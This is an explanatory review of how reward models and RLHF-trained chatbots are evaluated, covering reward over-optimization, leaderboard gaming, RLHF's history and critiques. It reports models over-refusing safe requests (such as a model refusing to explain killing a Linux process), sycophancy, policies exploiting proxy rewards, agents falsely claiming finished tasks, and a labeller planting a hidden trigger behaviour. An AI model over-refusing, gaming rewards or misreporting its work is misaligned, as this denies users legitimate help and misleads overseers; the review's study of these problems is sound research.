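Scoring an agent on a hidden reward is a good way to catch it exploiting the reward model. Its learned score rises while its true return stays low, as happened when Ibarz's team trained an Atari player against a frozen reward model. But researchers can use this test only where somebody has already written a reward, which is where comparisons are least needed. They also have to treat that reward as correct. The same formula produces both the simulated labeller's preferences and the final grade, so if it leaves out some kind of harm, the agent can cause that harm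 and still get the top grade.

### Weights, opinions and broken limits

Roboticists who describe a reward with a short list of weights can also check the weights themselves. In simulations, Sadigh's and Bıyık's groups hid a list of true weights $w^*$ and measured how closely the learned weights $w$ pointed in the same direction:

$$m=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w\cdot w^*}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w^*\rVert}\right]$$

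The average covers all the weights that are still plausible. A value of 1 means a perfect match. Doubling every weight changes neither $m$ nor the best behaviour.

A robot can make a bad decision even when $m$ is high. Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.6 to keeping a cup upright and 0.8 to keeping it away from people, and the program learns the two weights swapped. Then $m$ is still 0.96. But if the robot has to choose between a path that scores 1 for uprightness and 0 for distance and a path that scores the reverse, it will choose the first, which the person likes less.

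Real people have no list of true weights to check the learned ones against, so roboticists ask them to judge the finished behaviour. The exoskeleton volunteers did this without knowing the program's prediction, so they could not simply agree with it. User studies like this one can reveal a reward model's mistakes only if people can feel or see them during a short trial.

Control engineers judged a method by how many experiments it needed and how many limits it broke. The number of experiments, such as the 50 that Zhu needed for each controller, measures how much work a method takes but is weak evidence of how good the result is. Broken limits are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's preferences. If a reactor's coolant goes above 310 kelvin, a thermometer records it even if the engineer liked everything else about that run. But counting broken limits misses any danger that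 the engineers did not think to list.

### Predicted clicks and live experiments

Recommender researchers usually start with recorded behaviour. Rendle's group hid one item from each person's history, trained the program on the rest, and measured the share of unviewed items that ranked below the hidden one. In a shop with 4,000 products, a hidden purchase that ranks above 3,600 of them scores about 0.9. This test is quick and harms nobody, but it counts a film the person had never heard of but would have loved as a wrong answer.

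Companies then run A/B tests, giving a new version to a random group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Random assignment shows that the new version caused the difference, but somebody still has to decide whether the difference is good. A company that trains a system on clicks and also judges it by clicks will count exploitation as progress. In Carroll's simulation, the recommender that shifted its users' preferences would have scored better in such a test. Milli's audit of Twitter found a conflict over political tweets only because it also surveyed people about what they wanted to see.

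### How far can developers push a learned score?

Developers of language models had no hidden score for a good answer, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, created one. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train other reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the gold scores of the results.

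The proxy score was optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both methods led to over-optimization, meaning that the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues found that simple curves described the gold score $R$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

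$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors undo the improvement. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimization. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

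With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, quality is $d-0.25d^2$. It peaks at $d=2$, where the slope, $1-0.5d$, is zero, and returns to the starting model's average at $d=4$.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Beyond 147 answers, each additional answer makes the program's choice worse on average. The proxy score of the chosen answer keeps rising, so no one could tell from that score alone when to stop.

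The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000 and found that it predicted the result well. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. The same KL divergence can therefore mean very different amounts of optimization, depending on the method.

A fall requires proxy errors that get worse as the answers move away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is always better and then reward padding. Ordinary random noise added to the true quality can't fully explain the fall, because an answer with a higher proxy score would still be better on average, just by less than it seems.

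Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced over-optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than chance. A language model five times as large over-optimized by about the same amount. The KL penalty only stopped training sooner on the same curve and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. They also used the reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the value of fresh labels. If developers cover the same distance in $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts a gain of $\beta d\log k$. This agrees with what Christiano's group saw in Pong, but Gao and colleagues left testing the prediction to later work.

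The gold model makes this the clearest test of exploitation in language-model research, but it only stands in for a person. The gold and proxy models all came from the GPT-3 family and may share errors that the experiment can't reveal. The design also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want, such as the one in the experiment with the simulated robot hand. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and advised caution in applying the curves to stronger models.

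DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods still over-optimize. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

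### Does an accurate reward model produce a good chatbot?

Few developers have the resources to run an experiment like Gao's for every reward model. They can instead set aside some human comparisons and measure how many the reward model predicts correctly. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra put the usual maximum at 60–75%. Labellers often disagree, so a perfect score isn't possible, but nobody knows how much of the shortfall comes from disagreement and how much from a poor reward model.

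Lambert and Calandra use the term objective mismatch for a broader problem. Developers train a reward model to predict choices, train a policy to earn reward, and then judge the chatbot by something else, such as a set of exam questions. They tend to assume that progress on one brings progress on the others. The term comes from work on robots that learn to predict their surroundings and plan with those predictions, where the most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to the best actions. Lambert and Calandra's chatbot example is Llama 2, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of closing a program. A developer could have watched the reward rise during training without discovering this refusal. Conversely, Lambert suggested in an essay for Interconnects that a better preference model might lower a system's benchmark scores while reducing harm to historically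 underrepresented groups.

Held-out accuracy also can't show what happens when training exploits the reward model's errors, because the test answers usually predate the final policy. It is still somewhat informative, since Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal held-out error were equally robust to optimization.

In 2024 Lambert and others released RewardBench, the first widely used public test of reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, safety and reasoning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared RewardBench scores with the quality of chatbots trained with those reward models. Among the top reward models, higher scores tended to go with worse chatbots.

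*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. Each of its 1,865 prompts normally comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from previously unpublished real conversations. A separate set of questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several correct answers. A good reward model should prefer any correct answer to any wrong one, without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

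The researchers then checked whether the benchmark scores predicted how well reward models would choose answers on other tests. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of their choices, at 0.87.

The results differed for reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models. The language model initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60, as long as they suited the language model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they came from a different model family or had been trained on different prompts. The researchers concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and advised developers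 to follow the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

Gao's formula suggests caution about the 0.87 figure. Choosing the best of 16 answers produces a KL divergence of only 1.8, well short of the peak in the example above, so the benchmark predicts best where over-optimization is unlikely.

### Chatbot Arena

Developers can instead ask people which chatbot's answers they prefer. But Ziegler's team warned that when the judges come from the same group as the labellers, a chatbot may win just by satisfying that group. Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023, asks the public to judge. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and publishes a ranking. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

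Chatbot Arena uses comparisons much as Thurstone did, to measure things that already exist. But AI companies care about their rank there, and Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some had been optimizing for rank. They studied 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company could test many versions, release the one with the highest score and keep the other results secret. The highest of 27 scores will usually be inflated, because it is partly due to chance.

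It is hard to say how much too high the scores are, because the paper's simulated gains differ: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The researchers also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, so the gap was probably due to chance, but a chance gap of this size can move a model several places.

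Singh and colleagues were also concerned about training data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with prompts drawn from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. They acknowledged that several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

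The operators, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that their rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company. They objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. By their own calculation, choosing among 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the gain disappears as new votes come in. They noted that ArenaHard contains 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so it doesn't measure success with human voters.

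LMArena's point about new votes answers the complaint about luck well, because a lucky score doesn't last. But it doesn't address the concern that companies may tune models to please voters without improving their answers, since new voters will probably have the same tastes. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tested was an example of such tuning. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena later added the publicly downloadable version to the site separately.

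LMArena has also called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, but votes don't always track quality. In the Meta study of sycophancy, the site's voters tended to prefer the more agreeable answer even when a user's moral claim was invalid.

### Which tests would reward exploitation?

Gao's group designed its gold model to measure exploitation. Several other tests can reveal exploitation, although their designers had different aims, and some tests would count it as success.

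| Test | Main use | What happens if training exploits the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden true reward | Games and simulated robots | The score falls, unless the true reward has the same flaw |
| Gold reward model | Language-model research | The score falls, unless the gold model shares the error |
| Match with true weights | Simulated robots | No direct effect, but a poor match gives warning |
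| Blind user study | Physical robots | The score falls if people notice the problem |
| Broken limits | Control | The count rises if the behaviour breaks a listed limit |
| Predicting hidden clicks | Recommenders | Usually nothing, because the clicks came earlier |
| A/B test of engagement | Recommenders and chatbots | The score may rise |
| Held-out accuracy | Reward models | Usually nothing, because the answers came earlier |
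| Win rate with similar labellers | Chatbots | The score may rise |
| Public votes | Chatbots | The score may rise if voters share the labellers' tastes |

The tests that can reward exploitation need no written reward or list of limits, so companies can run them on almost any product.

### Public rankings in 2026

According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), the site, now called Arena, was earning $100 million a year from paid evaluations by June 2026. Arena had changed its rules since the dispute, but not in the way its critics had most wanted. Singh's group had asked it to publish every private result and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, suggesting three. Under the rules published in April (Arena, 2026), a company can still test several versions privately, and Arena still sends the results only to that company.

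Arena extended its warnings to more models. Under the policy in LMArena (2025), a score counted as provisional only if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Under the 2026 rules, Arena marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

The differences at the top are small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 points in late November and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in seventh place, at 1,503. That gap means voters should prefer Gemini's answer to Claude's about 53% of the time. The site notes that the ranking measures users' preferences, not ability.

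Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that even honest votes take work to interpret. In May 2026, Arena found that some voters favoured whichever answer appeared on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula to correct for both biases.

In June Arena began ranking AI agents by what users do, such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or asking for another attempt. This brought the kind of evidence recommender companies use into chatbot testing, along with some of the difficulties they had with it. One measure gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got things right the first time earned none. Arena changed the formula in September. *Artificial Analysis v5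 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that choosing which score to raise is harder than raising it.

In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which checks agents' work for unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task. A user who believes such a claim may be satisfied, so votes alone would not reveal the deception.

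## Did the safety reasons travel with the method, and did its spread make AI safer?

Arena started its Alignment Index nine years after OpenAI presented preference comparisons as a step towards safer AI. Many people used the method for other reasons in the meantime, and some had used parts of it long before OpenAI did. The table gives the purpose that researchers in each community stated in an influential paper. It includes three papers for language models because the purpose changed quickly there.

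| Community | Paper | Stated purpose | Role of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Thurstone, 1927 | Measure qualities that have no physical scale | None |
| Recommender systems | Rendle and colleagues, 2009 | Rank products or films for each customer | None |
| Reinforcement learning | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Teach robots tasks that experts can't demonstrate or reward by formula | None stated |
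| AI alignment | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Teach goals that people recognize but can't write down | OpenAI's main reason for the work |
| Robotics | Sadigh and colleagues, 2017 | Learn how people want a car to drive | A separate use of comparisons, to look for possible collisions |
| Control | Bemporad and Piga, 2019 | Find a machine's best settings | Fixed limits that the person's answers can't change |
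| Language models | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Correct mistakes that imitation leaves, and prepare for debate | One of two reasons |
| Language models | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Make a model follow its users' intentions | A step towards aligning future systems, next to a business case |
| Language models | Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Train on preferences without reinforcement learning | One of several reasons for controlling a model |

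Safety was the main reason given for the method in 2017, but it got only a brief mention by 2023. However, a paper's stated purpose is weak evidence of what researchers care about. Amodei and colleagues deliberately left arguments about superintelligence out of their 2016 paper, and researchers who worry about it today may also leave it out when they write about cheaper training.

### What surveys of papers show

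Two studies have counted papers on a much larger scale. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) asked how often researchers in AI safety work with researchers in AI ethics, who study fairness, accountability and present harms. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They mapped who had written papers together and found that 83.1% of these co-authorship links joined two people in the same field.

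The divide is probably less sharp than that figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, which the researchers took as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

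This matters for preference learning because ethics researchers tend to ask whose values a system represents, and developers skip that question when they pool many people's choices. The method had already reached language models by 2020, so the study can't show how it got there.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. Its main aim was to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. The data also show how safety research changed as it grew from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The paper counts in this table are calculated from the published shares.

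| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 56% (19 papers) | 33% (about 417) |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and risk testing | 18% (6 papers) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations, the abstract theory of goal-directed systems | 18% (6 papers) | 0.6% (about 8) |

The shares for 2020 are unreliable because they come from only 34 papers. Agent foundations' share of the field fell almost to zero, but the number of papers on it hardly changed. Interpretability's share also fell, even though the number of papers on it grew about twentyfold.

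Over the six years, 398 papers were mainly about alignment training, the category that best fits RLHF, and only 113 about scalable oversight, the problem that had led Christiano to the method. The count leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where other work on oversight may have appeared. About 1% of the safety papers studied people, surprisingly few for a field whose best-known method depends on human judgment.

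These numbers depend heavily on definitions. When Silva and Oduro compared the two studies, only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety research counted as safety under the newer, narrower definition. Most of the others fell under reliability or general machine learning.

Neither study counted citations, and citations wouldn't reveal motives either. A researcher who cites Christiano and colleagues may share their concern about safety, may only need the formula, or may be criticizing both. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship partly because citations are a noisy sign of how researchers receive an idea, but co-authorship doesn't capture what people learn by reading.

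Silva and Oduro came closer to measuring motives. They had a language model judge from each abstract whether safety was a side note, an equal goal or the main goal, and excluded 990 of the 3,172 papers that had first looked like safety research because it was only a side note. A second model agreed with such judgments 85% of the time. Since most papers pass this test, much of that agreement could be due to chance. Corrected for this, the agreement score was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect. An abstract also shows only what its authors chose to emphasize.

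### People who carried the reasons with them

Christiano's account of his years at OpenAI suggests that the safety reasons depended on particular people. When he started there full-time in 2017, he planned to apply the method to language models within about a year, then build a first version of amplification, in which AI systems help a person judge harder tasks. An early trial with Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-2, did not look promising enough to continue.

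Geoffrey Irving joined the same year and wanted to start with RLHF and then work on debate. In 2018 he started a larger team, which published the GPT-2 experiments in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, and its work on summaries made the method look ready for products.

Some of the team then began applying the method to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort in a separate team, and it produced InstructGPT. Others studied tasks in which people need help from AI to judge the result. Christiano left in early 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike took over his team.

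This history fits the table. The papers that treat safety as a main reason came from people who had worked together, and Amodei took the same concerns to Anthropic. It also shows how a team inside the same company could use the method without relying on the safety reasons for it. The product team could succeed without a solution to the oversight problem, so its success was little evidence of whether anyone was close to one.

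### Datasets and formulas that work without their reasons

Most people who use preference learning have never worked with Christiano, Irving or Amodei, and they can download what they need. The clearest evidence of what gets lost comes from *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), which examines the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai's group collected at Anthropic. By then, more than 1,000 papers had cited the work by Bai's group, and developers had trained over 200 models on the data.

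The researchers examined 100 of the citing papers, chosen by Google Scholar's measure of relevance. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to compare training algorithms or cited the work as background. Bai's group had described the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as a possible limitation of its data. Half of the surveyed papers mentioned this conflict, usually as a consequence of making models safer rather than of crude objectives or poor data.

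Chehbouni and colleagues also read about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% refused sensibly or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for example by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. One reader judged each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain. The data file marks each reply only as chosen or rejected, and someone who doesn't know how the data was collected could easily take "chosen" to mean "safe".

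Formulas are even easier to reuse. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) name the ranking loss from Rendle's group as a suitable way to fit a reward model, although the group developed it to rank products and films.

Sociologists call things that different groups share in this way boundary objects. In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described the specimens and maps at a zoology museum in Berkeley as boundary objects because amateur collectors and professional scientists used them for different purposes, without having to agree on why they mattered. Anthropic's dataset works similarly. A safety researcher can use it to study harm, and an algorithm designer can use it to show that a new training method beats DPO.

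The historian Peter Galison used the term "trading zone" for closer contact, in which physicists and engineers with different training worked out a simplified common language for joint projects. InstructGPT resembles such a project. Researchers concerned about alignment and colleagues who wanted a better product had to agree on instructions for labellers, and their paper explains both aims. People who download a dataset don't have to reach any such agreement with those who made it, which may be why the dataset's warnings disappeared so quickly.

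### What products needed

Commercial demand helps to explain how fast the method spread. InstructGPT had shown that it could make a model much more useful to customers at little extra cost, so companies had a reason to adopt the method whatever they believed about future AI.

Demand probably brought people into safety research as well. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and 580 in 2024. Work on attacks, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chatbots. The timing alone doesn't show how much of this growth came from products rather than from new funding or public debate.

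Products also help explain which safety reasons survived. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to refuse dangerous requests now, so harmlessness data became a routine part of training. The company can postpone the problem of judging work that no person can check. The counts of 398 papers on alignment training and 113 on scalable oversight fit this explanation, although oversight may also have fewer papers because it is harder to study.

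The method already existed when companies wanted it because Christiano and Irving had started the work years earlier, for reasons other than product demand. That is why some safety researchers later blamed them for what followed.

### Did early work on RLHF speed up a race?

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended the work he did on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solution. If nobody has tried RLHF, he argued, a warning that it will eventually fail persuades few people, and nobody can study the failure. He also said that building RLHF taught safety researchers which complicated plans were practical.

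He didn't think it had sped up AI much. He argued that training on good written examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought holding it back could be dangerous, because people would underestimate what AI systems could do and progress would come more suddenly when they found out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports discussion and research on AI safety, disagreed. He considered RLHF almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In his view it had removed a commercial bottleneck, because earlier chatbots tended to say things that embarrassed their makers. ChatGPT's success then set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He doubted that others would have done the same work soon. A year and a half had passed between GPT-3's release and ChatGPT's, by his count, and the only other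 leading lab with a similar system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. (The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it easy for many more people to use. The underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, which most people hadn't noticed but would have by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

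The two men put numbers on their disagreement, though both called them rough guesses. They estimated the harm as how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive because of ChatGPT.

| Estimate | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment caused by ChatGPT | Accepted about $10 billion, or 2–5% of a broadly defined total | About $10 billion |
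| Time by which ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | Small | At least half |
| Effect of Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | No figure |

Habryka's figures imply that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. His estimate is higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does. He also thought a much larger effect on the race was possible, and worried that more powerful companies in the field would make regulation harder. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. The user count reflects demand for the product, but doesn't measure how much of its appeal came from RLHF.

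Other evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, but the two may also have differed in their training data. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users. Habryka took this as a sign of what companies could sell without RLHF. His argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and Christiano thought that careful training on written examples would have produced a better chatbot.

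Later developments support part of Christiano's case. By 2026 DeepSeek was building strong chatbots without a training stage called RLHF. But this came after years of work on RLHF, so it doesn't show what a company could have sold in 2022 without RLHF. Nobody can observe how long the method would have taken to appear without the safety researchers.

Christiano had expected debate and similar schemes to start working soon after RLHF, but they needed models about a hundred times larger than he had thought. He conceded that safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime, and he considered this the best argument that his work had done little good.

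He also thought that critics had a stronger case against safety researchers who helped train large language models than against RLHF itself. But the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Dario Amodei has since said that OpenAI's safety team scaled up language models because the existing ones were not capable enough for RLHF. If so, estimates that count only RLHF's effect on ChatGPT leave out a potentially larger way the safety work sped up AI.

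### Does RLHF hide the problems it was meant to solve?

Another objection to RLHF would hold even without an AI race. RLHF trains a model to stop doing things that look bad to people, so it leaves in place harmful behaviour that looks fine and removes the visible signs that might have led somebody to investigate.

Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also deliberately train a model with a weak judge and check the results with a better judge, which makes realistic failures easier to produce and study. Gao's group had recently done this with its gold and proxy reward models. Later experiments on sycophancy and simulated users gave researchers more failures to study.

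Casper and colleagues were more worried about companies that rely on the method. They argued that RLHF tends to produce failures that people find hard to spot, because it optimizes for human approval. They cited an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. OpenAI's tests failed to detect the sycophancy of the 2025 GPT-4o update. The public noticed it within days, but a subtler fault could have lasted much longer.

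Their survey lists 23 problems with RLHF and calls 10 of them fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. Better practice should solve the other 13. For example, a malicious labeller might prefer harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, and so plant a hidden behaviour in the model. Companies can reduce this risk by choosing and checking their labellers more carefully.

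One fundamental problem is that richer feedback takes more effort to collect. Suppose that answers of type A are always worth 1 to a person. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the person recognizes this only 40% of the time and otherwise judges them worthless. Even by the person's own judgments, B is worth 4 on average, but they choose A in 60% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these choices will favour A. Asking for numerical scores would reveal the difference, but people find scores harder to give and use them less consistently.

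Casper's group did not want developers to abandon RLHF. It recommended several layers of protection that fail in different ways, and asked companies to tell the public or independent auditors:

- how they chose and trained their labellers, and which examples the labellers judged
- how they measured the quality of the labels and treated disagreement
- how they tested the reward model and the finished policy, including deliberate attempts to make them fail
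- which failures they expect, and how they will detect and correct them after release.

Companies have followed this advice only in part. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and described GPT-4o's reward signals after the update went wrong. But companies still have not disclosed how much human preference data their latest models use.

Outside checks also seem rare in research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers, four of them about RLHF. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. One person coded this small sample, so the result is tentative.

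### When a more capable model counts as a safer one

Christiano warned in 2023 against treating every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested a related worry in *Safetywashing*. The title refers to presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. They then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

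| Test, scored so that higher means safer | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench, in which a language model judges conversations | 78.7% |
| GPQA, hard science questions used in research on oversight | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, based on public votes | 62.1% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two tests of human preference behaved much like additional capability tests. This makes sense because people prefer assistants that know more. A company could raise either score by training a larger model and call the result better aligned. More capable models were also more sycophantic. This correlation was almost as strong among base models, at −65.6%, which suggests that preference training was not the only cause.

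These correlations cover models released up to 2024. They show that a high preference score is poor evidence of safety, but not that preference training has no effect on safety. To measure that effect, researchers have to train the same model with and without the safety data.

Chehbouni and colleagues did this with three older models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using DPO. After training on helpfulness data alone, the models refused at most 1.4% of unsafe requests. With harmlessness data added, they refused between 44% and 63%. This is direct evidence of a benefit, although the researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and so included some answers in which the model had only failed to understand.

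The same training made the models refuse 16% to 34% of safe requests, up from almost none. One model refused 92% of harmless questions that mentioned African Americans but 20% of those that mentioned older people. The researchers suspected that the models had learned to associate some groups with harm, because words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data. Removing every example that named a group reduced that model's refusals of safe requests from 34% to 23%, but it also reduced refusals of unsafe requests from 61% to 49%.
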